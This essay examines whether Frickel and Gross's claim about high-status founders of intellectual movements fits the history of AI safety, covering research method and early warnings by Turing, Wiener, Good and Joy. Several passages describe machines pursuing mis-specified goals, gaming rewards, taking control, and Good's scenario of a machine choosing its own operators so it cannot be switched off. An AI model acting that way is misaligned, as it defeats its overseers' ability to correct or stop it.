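# Do High-Status Insiders Start Scientific Movements? Frickel and Gross's Claim and the Outsider Origins of AI Safety

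## What do Frickel and Gross claim about who starts intellectual movements?

A scientific/intellectual movement is a collective effort to pursue a research programme or project of thought against resistance from others in the field. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) coined the term in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* and proposed that such movements are more likely to emerge when people of high intellectual standing have complaints about the main tendencies of their day. AI safety looks like a counterexample, because bloggers, philosophers and self-taught writers were prominent among its early advocates, while Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three of the best-known AI researchers, took up the cause later. Whether it is a counterexample depends first on what Frickel and Gross claimed, which other writers often repeat in a different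 form.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, above all from systems that people cannot control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Researchers later turned that worry into technical work on alignment (giving a system the aims its designers intend), control (limiting the harm a system can do even if its aims are wrong) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model). *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of the field, also includes people who work on evaluation and governance, and describes them all as a community with common methods and overlapping funders. AI ethics is a separate community, concerned more with harms that AI already does, though *Measuring the Machine*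 (2026) makes this distinction only for convenience and notes that the definitions are still changing. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety "nascent", noted that it had no independent conference, and listed Russell's endorsement among the recent ones.

### What counts as a movement

Frickel and Gross took their model from the study of social movements. They thought that a group trying to change a science, like a group trying to change a society, has to find members, money and a message, and faces opponents. Muehlhauser's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) lists six features of such a group, mostly in Frickel and Gross's own words. Muehlhauser was interviewing Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation founded in 2000, so at least some people in AI safety knew the theory while their own field was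 young. Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller's *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (2025) examines a current case from biology. It studies supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, who want evolutionary theory to give a larger role to organisms and their environments, as a movement in Frickel and Gross's sense.

A movement needs a more or less coherent programme for intellectual change that its core members knowingly pursue. The biologists argue that genetic mutation and natural selection are not enough to explain evolution, because inheritance outside the genes and changes induced by the environment also steer it. The practices at the core of the programme must also be contentious by the standards of the field. If nobody objects, researchers don't need a movement and can do what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, solving problems within a framework that everyone accepts.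 The biologists have met many objections, and opponents of a Royal Society meeting on their ideas reportedly compared it to letting advocates of homeopathy organise one.

Frickel and Gross call every movement political because changing what a field studies also changes who gets its attention, posts and money, and the people who stand to lose will resist. Their theory leaves aside whether a movement's ideas are true. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he thought it "largely mistaken" to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances behind them. Explaining AI safety with this theory would therefore not show whether the movement's warnings are correct.

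The fourth feature is organised collective action, so a lone dissenter, however famous, does not amount to a movement. AI safety clearly has this feature. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, found a close-knit community that used online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and had its own jargon. Movements also have a finite life. In the passage that Veigl and colleagues quote, a movement often begins with the announcement of a bold new programme, and it ends either by disappearing or by becoming something more settled, such as a subfield or a discipline. Finally, movements have different aims. Some take up a neglected topic, others bring a new theory or method to an established one, and others try to redraw the boundaries between fields.

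None of the six features concerns the members' rank, so who starts movements is an empirical question. Frickel and Gross answer it in the first of their four propositions.

### The four propositions

According to the first proposition, a movement has a better chance of emerging when "high-status intellectual actors harbor complaints" about what they take to be the main trends in the thinking of their time. The philosopher Daniel Little quotes all four propositions in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), and the other three are about what helps movements succeed. Movements are more likely to succeed when conditions give them access to key resources, and the more access they have to places where members can meet and win over recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. Their success also depends on framing, which means presenting their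 ideas in a way that addresses the concerns of people already in the field.

*R5* (2023), one reader's detailed notes on the article, explains what these involve. Money and chances to publish are the two basic resources, but prestige, jobs and organisations matter too. Lower-status members are important because they do the routine research that earns a movement its credit and run its conferences and journals. Framing includes telling a story about the movement's origins and founders and explaining clearly how it differs from its rivals.

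So only the first proposition is about emergence, the point at which a movement comes to exist. The rest are about success, meaning whether the movement later gains members, prestige and institutional stability. The distinction matters for AI safety because the eminent AI researchers who arrived late could have greatly affected the movement's success without having any part in starting it.

A movement can emerge without succeeding, as happened to Vladimir Bekhterev (1857–1927), a celebrated Russian neurologist and psychiatrist who set out to rebuild psychology as an "objective" science. Byford (2016), in *V. M. Bekhterev in Russian Child Science, 1900s–1920s*, treats his campaign as a movement in Frickel and Gross's sense. Bekhterev had the status and the complaint described in their first proposition, and he founded laboratories, a society and a journal, so the movement emerged much as they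 would expect. In the study of children, however, it won less support before the 1917 revolution than the "experimental pedagogy" of the psychologist Aleksandr Nechaev, despite Bekhterev's fame. Nechaev offered a scientific basis to teachers, whose subject Russian universities did not accept as an academic discipline. Byford explains the difference by the audiences the two men sought and the ways they presented their programmes, which fall under recruitment and framing in Frickel and Gross's theory.

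Other writers have associated high status with sustaining a movement rather than starting one. *Meaningful public involvement* (2025), an article on opening research institutions to the public, describes scientific/intellectual movements as "bottom-up" by definition and warns that their effects may not last without the support of authorities and senior staff. The hypothesis that junior people start movements and senior people sustain them is reasonable, and may even suit AI safety better, but Frickel and Gross did not propose it and their definition does not require it.

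### Why high status should matter

Frickel and Gross begin their argument for the first proposition with grievance. They found a sense of grievance behind every movement in the historical studies they drew on, and they treat it as a precondition. In Little's psychological reading, people with a grievance are ready to respond when someone tries to mobilise them.

Openly breaking with the mainstream of a field is risky for anyone who works in it, because its mainstream members review papers and decide who gets hired. Dissenters mainly risk their professional reputation, which is mild compared with the prison or death that some political activists face, but still serious for a scholar. *R5* argues that the pursuit of status or strategic gain cannot by itself explain why people take this risk, and that they must be genuinely irritated by the prevailing approach or genuinely doubt it.

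Older, high-status intellectuals can act on the doubt because they have freedom and resources, and a failed venture will not end their careers. Well-connected younger scholars are in a somewhat similar position, but they are not yet as protected from the pressures of the field. A movement's emergence therefore depends on whether high-status people are both willing and able to act on their grievances.

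The argument and the proposition differ slightly. The proposition requires only that eminent people "harbor" complaints, which they could do in private, while the argument about risk is about people who act. An eminent scientist who only shares misgivings privately with colleagues fits the proposition but doesn't support the argument. This difference matters for the AI case, where one could look either for eminent people who had complaints or for eminent people who acted on them.

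Frickel and Gross also assume that the dissenter has something to lose in the field. Someone with no post in AI research doesn't risk losing one by dissenting, which is an important point in theories of outsider innovation. Frickel and Gross could reply that an outsider also has few of the resources needed to turn a complaint into a collective effort.

The supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis fit the argument about risk fairly well. Veigl and colleagues formally interviewed fourteen of them, all tenured professors, and report that the wider community also consists largely of researchers with secure careers and high visibility. But the fieldwork took place mainly in 2018 and 2019, so it shows who belonged to the movement then, not necessarily who started it. Veigl and colleagues also do not compare the supporters with other evolutionary biologists, among whom those who speak up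 in public debates may be mostly tenured as well.

Frickel and Gross's own example is Harold Garfinkel's break with Talcott Parsons. Parsons was the leading theorist of mid-century American sociology, and he explained social order through large abstract systems of norms and roles. Garfinkel, his former student, came to think that such theories overlooked how people produce order themselves from moment to moment, and he drew on the work of the exiled philosopher Alfred Schutz. Deliberately Considered's *In Memoriam*, an obituary, describes how Garfinkel slowly developed a language for studying the methods people use to make sense of a situation while they are in it. He named this study ethnomethodology. In the 1960s, scholars who had lost patience with abstract sociology took it up, among them Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff.

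The example has a central tendency, a complaint against it and a movement that followed. Garfinkel's status is less clear. The blog essay *Part 1. Downstream from Goffman* (2013) dates his position to the 1950s, before it had its name, and calls him "a shadowy figure until the mid-1960s". If that is right, he was a fairly junior scholar when he formed the complaint, though he had studied under the most important man in the discipline, and his own fame seems to have come with the movement. In that case, the example supports what Frickel and Gross say about well-connected younger scholars better than it supports the proposition itself. It also shows that the date chosen for a movement's emergence can affect whether its founder counts as high-status, since a founder who looks eminent in hindsight may have been little known at the time.

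### How far the claim reaches

Frickel and Gross hedged the proposition, but others who repeat it tend to drop the hedges. All four of their propositions hold only if other things are equal, and the first is only about what is "more likely". The claim could therefore still be true if a movement arose without any high-status complainants, or if high-status people complained for decades without a movement forming. Grudnikov (2025) leaves out the likelihood in *Possibilities of Applying the Sociological Theory of Intellectual Movements*, where he writes that movements arise from the discontent of high-status intellectuals and scholars. He takes one case, the Russian movement for restorative justice (which tries to reconcile offenders with their victims), to have confirmed the theory. His case does include people of standing, such as respected jurists who had helped to draft the judicial reform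 plan of 1991, but a single case can neither confirm nor refute a claim about likelihood.

Frickel and Gross did not present the propositions as established findings. Muehlhauser describes them as promising in light of the case studies and "merely a starting point". In his reply, Frickel said that later scholars had mostly added to the theory and rarely challenged it. He also said that case studies, which made up most of the follow-up work, could not yield general conclusions by themselves. He wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries, and was still looking for a way to identify and code movements systematically over long periods. Without a systematic count, it is hard to say how often movements start without eminent backers. The article is still used in teaching, and the University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026* (2026) lists it in the same section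 as Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

Besides the well-connected young, Frickel and Gross describe another source of dissent that does not depend on high status. A field can change because new kinds of people enter it. Their example is urban studies in the 1960s, when women and African-American scholars joined the field and found that the prevailing wisdom did not do justice to their own experience. These scholars' grievance came from their lives outside the discipline, but they were hardly outsiders in the full sense, since they were working in it.

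The last qualification concerns ties to politics. Some movements stay inside an intellectual field, while others have links to a wider social movement, as women's studies had to feminism. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross expect younger thinkers to lead the purely internal kind more often, and older ones to lead the political kind, because a senior scholar can survive the career damage that comes with taking a political stand. If the summary is accurate, this is in slight tension with their main argument that older people of high status are best placed to lead movements in general, although a young scholar can also have high status. AI safety has been both a research programme and a public cause, so it does not fit neatly into either category.

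### "Intellectual actors" and insiders

The most important detail for the AI case is that Frickel and Gross wrote of high-status "intellectual actors", not "insiders", and did not require that a person's standing come from the field the movement's members want to change. The common paraphrase, that insiders or elites start intellectual movements, is narrower. Arthur (2009), in *Thinking Outside the Master's House*, for instance, describes the theory as one about "intellectual elites" and contrasts it with her own view that political and intellectual outsiders create many new disciplines. "Elites" is a fair enough word for people of high status, but "outsiders" is not its opposite, because a person can be both.

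Bekhterev had made his name in neurology and was based in medicine, but he wanted to overhaul psychology, which in Russia still belonged to the philosophy departments. Byford writes that psychology's weak scientific credentials left it open to "innovation" from outside. Bekhterev was an intruder by the standards of academic psychology, but it would be odd to deny that he was a high-status intellectual actor with a complaint.

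The same holds for AI. A distinguished physicist or philosopher who objects to the direction of AI research has high status but is an outsider to the field. Such a person's objection supports the proposition as written. If one misreads the proposition as a claim about insiders, the objection is irrelevant or even counts against it. This misreading alone could explain much of the apparent conflict between Frickel and Gross's claim and the history of AI safety. How much it explains depends on what standing the early advocates had, and in which fields.

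The argument about risk fits the wider reading less well. It describes dissenters whose tenure and reputation protect them against colleagues in their own field. An eminent outsider is safe for a different reason, since AI researchers, for example, have no say over a philosopher's job. The conclusion still holds, because both can dissent safely. But the outsider lacks some of what made the insider's dissent effective, such as students, laboratory space and a say in what the journals publish. Eminent outsiders might therefore be better at voicing complaints than at building a research programme on them, although Bekhterev, who had his own laboratories, did both.

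The proposition is also loose about the complaint's target. The complaint must be against what the complainers "understand to be" the central tendencies of the day, so they could start a movement even if they misjudged where the field was going.

### Conditions and mechanisms

Little's more basic objection is that the article identifies few mechanisms, the particular processes by which one thing brings about another. He favours social science explanations that identify these processes, but he thinks Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that make a movement more or less likely. He compares this to Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which looked for background conditions common to the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Frickel and Gross do insist that anyone using the theory must specify the precise mechanisms by which a field's surroundings shape a movement, but Little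 sees "very little discussion of concrete mechanisms" in the article itself. He would rather call the result a set of generalisations about what helps and hinders movements than a general theory. His objection draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that episodes of political protest differ so much that a list of their common conditions doesn't explain much, and that the insight comes from the processes at work inside them.

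Little's criticism seems right about the article as a whole but somewhat too harsh on the first proposition. He grants that grievance and the arrival of newcomers are mechanisms, at least in outline. The argument about risk adds another mechanism by giving a reason why the same grievance would lead a senior professor to act and a junior one to keep quiet. But neither the proposition nor the reasoning behind it explains how one eminent person's complaint becomes an organised effort by many people, or why some complaints never do.

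In 2014 Frickel instead called for larger comparisons and longer stretches of history. That is the natural way to test a claim about likelihood, but a study of AI safety alone cannot do it. A single case is better suited to Little's kind of question: whether the people who started the movement had a grievance, what they risked by acting on it, and whether high standing, their own or someone else's, made the difference.

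## What would count as evidence for or against the claim?

Whether a movement that began without eminent backing would refute Frickel and Gross depends on how strong a link they meant between complaints by high-status people and new movements. Such a complaint could be necessary for a movement to emerge, sufficient to produce one, or just something that makes one more likely. They state only the last and weakest of these claims. Little notes in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* that they work with probabilistic versions of necessary and sufficient conditions. Their one strict condition is that every movement needs someone with a grievance, and it does not specify that person's rank.

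### The claim as a comparison of rates

In symbols, the proposition is:

P(movement | high-status complaint) > P(movement | no such complaint)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the share of cases with a high-status complaint in which a movement emerges, and the right side is the same share among cases without one. A case here could be one field during one decade, so that physics in the 1920s and sociology in the 1960s would be two cases. Suppose someone had examined 500 of them and found the following (the numbers are invented):

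| | Movement | No movement | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status complaint | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| No such complaint | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |

The proposition holds in this imaginary world, since a movement is twice as likely where eminent people complain. Yet 40 of the 60 movements began without eminent backing, because cases without an eminent complainant are four times as common. A movement picked at random from the 60 would therefore probably look like a counterexample. The 40 movements do show that high-status complaint isn't necessary, and the 80 complaints that led to no movement show that it isn't sufficient.

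A difference in rates would still not prove that the complaints helped cause the movements. For example, a run of failed experiments could both upset a field's leading figures and push its junior members to organise. This is one reason the proposition applies only if other things are equal. A fair test would compare fields in similar trouble, including some whose eminent members have complained and some whose eminent members have not.

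### Why a list of movements is not enough

Most histories of intellectual movements cover only the cases in the "Movement" column of the table. Suppose the 60 movements were the same, but 400 of the 500 cases had a high-status complaint and only 100 did not. Movements would then have formed in 5% of the cases with a high-status complaint and 40% of the cases without one, and the proposition would be false. Because the 60 movements are the same in both versions, studying them alone can't show whether the proposition is true.

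Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, says this provides only half the information needed. Her main example is the belief that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and repressed or co-opted their workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions) and compared the scores with growth per person between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample they accounted for only 7%, and more repression was associated with slightly slower growth. She added that this simple test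 could not refute the hypothesis, because other factors might be hiding a real effect.

Frickel and Gross illustrated their theory with "positive and negative cases", and Little says that they made a point of including failed movements. Failed movements are a useful contrast for their three propositions about success. The first proposition is about emergence, so testing it requires cases in which no movement formed at all, because even a failed movement has emerged. Such cases are hard to find, since few people write histories of movements that never started.

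In a July 2014 interview, Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies do not generalise, and he listed questions for comparative work. They included whether some kinds of academic institution are better than others at nurturing movements, and whether some areas of science or the humanities tend not to produce them. An answer to the second question would start to fill the "No movement" column.

His model was research on "cycles of protest", in which sociologists coded decades of newspaper reports and found that protests cluster in waves. He suspected that intellectual movements cluster too, perhaps in the 1930s, when social psychology and criminology took shape, and in the 1970s, when universities set up programmes in women's studies and African American studies. He thought publication records and topic modelling (software that sorts texts by subject) might help supply the data. Such a survey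 would record the fields and decades without movements as well as those with them. Researchers would still have to find out whether eminent people in each field and decade had complaints, and journals don't record private complaints. A survey based on journals might also date AI safety too late, since much of its early writing appeared on blogs.

A smaller part of the theory is easier to test. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, studied which scholars use unconventional research methods. They expected high status, which they measured partly by gender and by the prestige of a scholar's institution, to protect scholars from the risk that others will undervalue their work. This is close to Frickel and Gross's reason for expecting eminent people to dissent. The study also includes scholars who kept to conventional methods, which gives it a comparison group that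 a list of rebels lacks. But it concerns individual choices, and many scholars could adopt an unconventional method without any movement forming.

### What a single case can do

Flyvbjerg (2006), a well-known critic of the view of case studies that Frickel holds, argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that one can sometimes generalise from a single case, depending on what it is and how the researcher chose it. For example, in the 1960s the sociologist John Goldthorpe and his colleagues tested the idea that well-paid British workers were ceasing to be a separate class. They chose Luton, a prosperous industrial town where the idea was most likely to hold, and found that a distinct working-class culture survived even there. If the idea failed in Luton, it would probably fail in less favourable places too.

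The equivalent test of Frickel and Gross's claim would be a field with many eminent, secure and openly dissatisfied people in which no movement formed. AI safety is a different kind of case, and we are discussing it because it looks like an exception, so we can learn little from it about how common exceptions are.

A single movement that began without complaints from high-status insiders would refute the strict reading that such complaints are necessary, so it makes sense to test that reading by starting from known movements. For this reason, *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* calls for reconsidering the rule against choosing cases by their outcome. Testing whether complaints are sufficient requires cases where they didn't lead to a movement, such as eminent people complaining about AI for years while no movement formed.

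*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) calls a case "deviant" if a general theory explains it poorly. One deviant case can disconfirm a claim that allows no exceptions, provided that the case belongs to the population the claim is about. AI safety might not belong to that population, because a movement must by definition meet resistance. If AI researchers had never heard of the early advocates, one could argue that there was no resistance yet, and therefore no movement.

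More often, researchers use a deviant case to look for a cause that the theory left out. For AI safety, the obvious candidates are its online forums, its career advice and the large amounts of money that Ahmed and colleagues mention in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Perhaps donors and forums did for AI safety what eminent professors do for other movements. Seawright and Gerring would then want the idea tested on more cases. If it is right, other movements that began without eminent backing should often have had similar substitutes. The sources on AI safety can't test that prediction, but they can show whether the substitutes came early enough to matter.

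### Whose status, and what kind of complaint?

Whether AI safety had high-status complainants at its start depends on the field in which one measures status, what counts as a complaint, and when the movement started.

Because the proposition allows for status in any intellectual field, whether any eminent person complained is a separate question from whether any eminent AI researcher did. Status that someone gained through the movement should not count for either question, because it cannot help explain how the movement began. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, and any fame a person gains inside such an ecosystem should be excluded for this reason.

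A complaint can be a private belief, a public criticism, or an organised effort to change the field. Private belief fits the word "harbor" in the proposition, but it is a poor test. In almost any field at almost any time, some eminent person is privately unhappy with its direction, so there would be hardly any cases without a complaint to use for comparison. Private doubts are also hard to date, and people who later join a cause may remember having them earlier than they did.

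If only organised effort counted, the claim would be nearly true by definition. Organised collective action is part of the definition of a movement, so an eminent scientist who founds an institute and recruits colleagues to change the field has already done most of what starting a movement requires.

Public criticism is therefore the most useful grade for a test. A critical lecture, article or signed letter has a date, and many eminent people never produce one. The criticism must also be aimed at the pursuit of more capable AI without comparable work on keeping it under control. An eminent computer scientist who complained that AI was overhyped, or that it would never work, was making a different complaint about the field. Finally, the criticism must come before the movement, but not so long before that it concerns a different period, since the proposition is about the tendencies "of the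 day".

### When did AI safety start?

There are at least four plausible starting dates, and the later the date, the better the proposition looks.

The earliest candidate date for the start of AI safety is 2000, when the organisation now called MIRI was founded. If AI safety began then, established AI researchers had almost no part in it, and support for Frickel and Gross's claim would have to come from earlier warnings or from people who were eminent in other fields. But one small institute is weak evidence of a collective effort, and its founding date does not show when its members took up the complaint that later defined the movement.

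The evidence that a movement existed is much stronger for the period from 2005 to 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong gave people in different places somewhere to argue and find one another. If the movement began in this period, whether it supports Frickel and Gross's claim depends almost entirely on which field we choose. Bostrom's post at a leading university is some evidence of standing in philosophy, but he was an outsider to AI research.

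A start in 2014–16 would fit the proposition much better, because Stuart Russell had publicly taken up the cause by then. One could reasonably argue for this date on the grounds that AI safety was previously a concern without a research programme. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with defining a technical research agenda around five problems, including reward hacking (a system earning its reward in a way its designers did not intend) and supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. However, *Mind the Gap!* also treats the agenda as putting Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's older ideas into practice. In addition, the definition of a movement covers a "project of thought", which need not be technical.

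The last candidate for the movement's start, 2023, is too late. That date would make AI safety a textbook example of the proposition, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the movement that year. But workshops and panels on AI safety were already regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the main AI conferences, in 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* called the field "nascent". Hinton and Bengio's joining was therefore part of the movement's later success.

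Some critics would date the start of the AI safety movement before 2000. *Whose Safety?* draws on Gebru and Torres (2024), who connect AI safety with transhumanism, Extropianism and several related ideologies, which they see as a second wave of eugenics. Their argument is about where the ideas came from rather than when the movement began. Nearly every movement draws on earlier ideas, and counting those as its beginning would make it hard to date the start of any movement.

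The safest approach is to use the definition to date the movement's emergence before looking at who was involved. By that definition, the movement emerged when several people first did organised work together on a shared and contentious programme. This suggests a date of 2005–09, or possibly a little earlier, which makes it difficult to count Russell's support as a cause of its emergence.

### A movement that had read the theory

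The evidence is also harder to interpret if a movement's members know the theory. In the 2014 interview, Muehlhauser asked who might put this kind of research to practical use. Frickel replied that one could think of it as "something like a recipe" for collective action by experts, though still under development, and that its most obvious users would be academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. Muehlhauser worked for an organisation with much the same aim.

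In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI, where the funder was most likely to apply the lessons. One lesson, about relations with established scientists, came from cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates of both courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. The hostility that followed plausibly stunted both fields.

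Others in the movement also thought about whom to win over. In the LessWrong post *Interpersonal approaches for x risk education*, TurnTrout asked how to bring more AI researchers into alignment work and worried that professors and high-status researchers might be more dismissive than others. TurnTrout did not need sociology to see that such people would be valuable allies. There is also no sign that the interview with Frickel changed what MIRI did.

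Still, if a movement seeks out eminent supporters, their complaints may be a result of the movement rather than a cause of it. How much this matters again depends on when the movement began. The interview came too late to affect events in 2000 or 2005–09, but it came just as leading AI researchers were beginning to speak up, so anyone who dates the movement to 2014–16 has to take the possibility seriously. The relevant evidence is whether each eminent supporter had objected to the direction of AI research before anyone from the movement approached them.

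## Did eminent scientists warn about AI before there was a movement?

Several eminent people warned about intelligent machines long before anyone from AI safety could have approached them. Alan Turing did so in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1965. Bill Joy followed in 2000, the year MIRI was founded. If a complaint from a high-status person were enough to start a movement, at least one of these warnings should have started one, but none did. However, only complaints about the direction of AI research are relevant here, and some of the warnings were not complaints.

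### Turing's prediction

Turing worked out in 1936 what computers can in principle calculate, and by 1951 he was working on one of the first computers at the University of Manchester. That year he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on a BBC radio programme whose regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He spent most of the talk defending the idea that machines could think. Near the end, he assumed that they could and considered what would follow. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

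Turing proposed no safeguards and did not ask anyone to stop. There was also no field yet to complain about, since AI only got its name in the mid-1950s. He spent much of his remaining time on the mathematics of how patterns form in living things, and he died in 1954.

### Wiener's complaint

Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was famous well beyond mathematics. A few years after his book *Cybernetics* (1948) came out, TIME called him a prophet whom hard-headed businessmen listened to. His best-known warning began as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959 and appeared in the journal *Science* the following May.

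Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing can come out of it that they have not put in. His evidence was checkers programs that reviewed their past games and changed how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could beat the people who had written them, using tactics those people had not foreseen. Wiener also argued that because machines work much faster than humans can think, their makers might not understand what a machine was doing until it had done it, and so might not know when to turn it off.

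This made it important to give the machine the right purpose from the start, a concern now called alignment. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people who use machines they cannot interrupt must make sure that the machine's purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

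Unlike Turing's talk, Wiener's article is a complaint. He criticised the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead with new powers is always better, and used recent work on learning machines as his example. But his target was automation in general, and he did not say what AI researchers should do differently.

It was also part of a long campaign. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his account of deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new technology. He had approached American trade unions in the 1940s, but he wrote in the text reprinted as Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* that their officials were unprepared for questions that concerned "the very existence of labor". Newspapers did pay attention, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces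 a clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". After the 1960 article he wrote another book for general readers, *God and Golem, Inc.*, on cybernetics and religion. He received the National Medal of Science in 1964 and died the same year.

### How AI researchers answered Wiener

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. He insisted that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer has set.

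This was the belief that Wiener had set out to refute, partly with the example of programs like Samuel's own. Samuel had written the rule by which his program learned, so he could fairly say that even its surprising moves ultimately came from him. But Wiener's argument does not require machines to have a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified, and Samuel's reply does not address the harm that results when this differs from what the owner wanted.

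Samuel still disagreed with Wiener two decades later. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Samuel approved of that paper and regretted that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, which he thought had proved largely unjustified. But he also explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because Wiener wrongly expected computers always to be severely limited.

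In a book review excerpted in SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024), John McCarthy recalled that he coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, describes McCarthy's approach as closer to logic and Wiener's as closer to statistics and control theory. McCarthy did not mention Wiener's warnings as a reason for the split, but it left Wiener, the most eminent critic of learning machines in 1960, outside the field that called itself AI.

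### Good's two positions

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war. In 1965 he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He was less famous than Turing or Wiener, but AI researchers had heard his ideas directly. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* drew on a talk he gave in the AI sessions of an engineering conference in January 1963, according to his own note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

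Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to take machines far beyond human intelligence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

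In the passage, Good mentions the danger only in that condition. He opens the paper by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early, so in 1965 he was encouraging AI researchers to go faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

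Good showed more concern in his other papers. In one from 1959, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he predicted that the explosion would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and said it was important to give machines the aim of serving people. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. In a passage that Muehlhauser also quotes, he explained why switching off the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good continued to work mainly in statistics, and nobody seems to have started the association.

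### Joy's call for restraint

Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. He had also written much of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system. In a news report on his essay, Markoff (2000) called him one of America's leading technical authorities and presented him as dissenting from his optimistic industry.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Until then he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. Progress in molecular electronics convinced him that computers could be a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought would be enough for human-level machine intelligence. His main worry was that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do enormous damage.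 He also feared that intelligent robots would replace humanity. He did not believe that defences would work and saw only one realistic option, "relinquishment", which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy did more than publish the essay. He had already raised the issues at two events sponsored by the Aspen Institute, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up along with its work on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. But AI was only one of his concerns. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and he joined the debate as a "generalist". No research movement formed around his proposals, and he later went into venture capital.

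### Why no movement followed

One explanation is that capable machines seemed remote. Joy's history supports this, because he became worried only when he came to believe that they might arrive within about 30 years. Others had reason to distrust such forecasts. Replying to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts expected a nuclear generator in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse.

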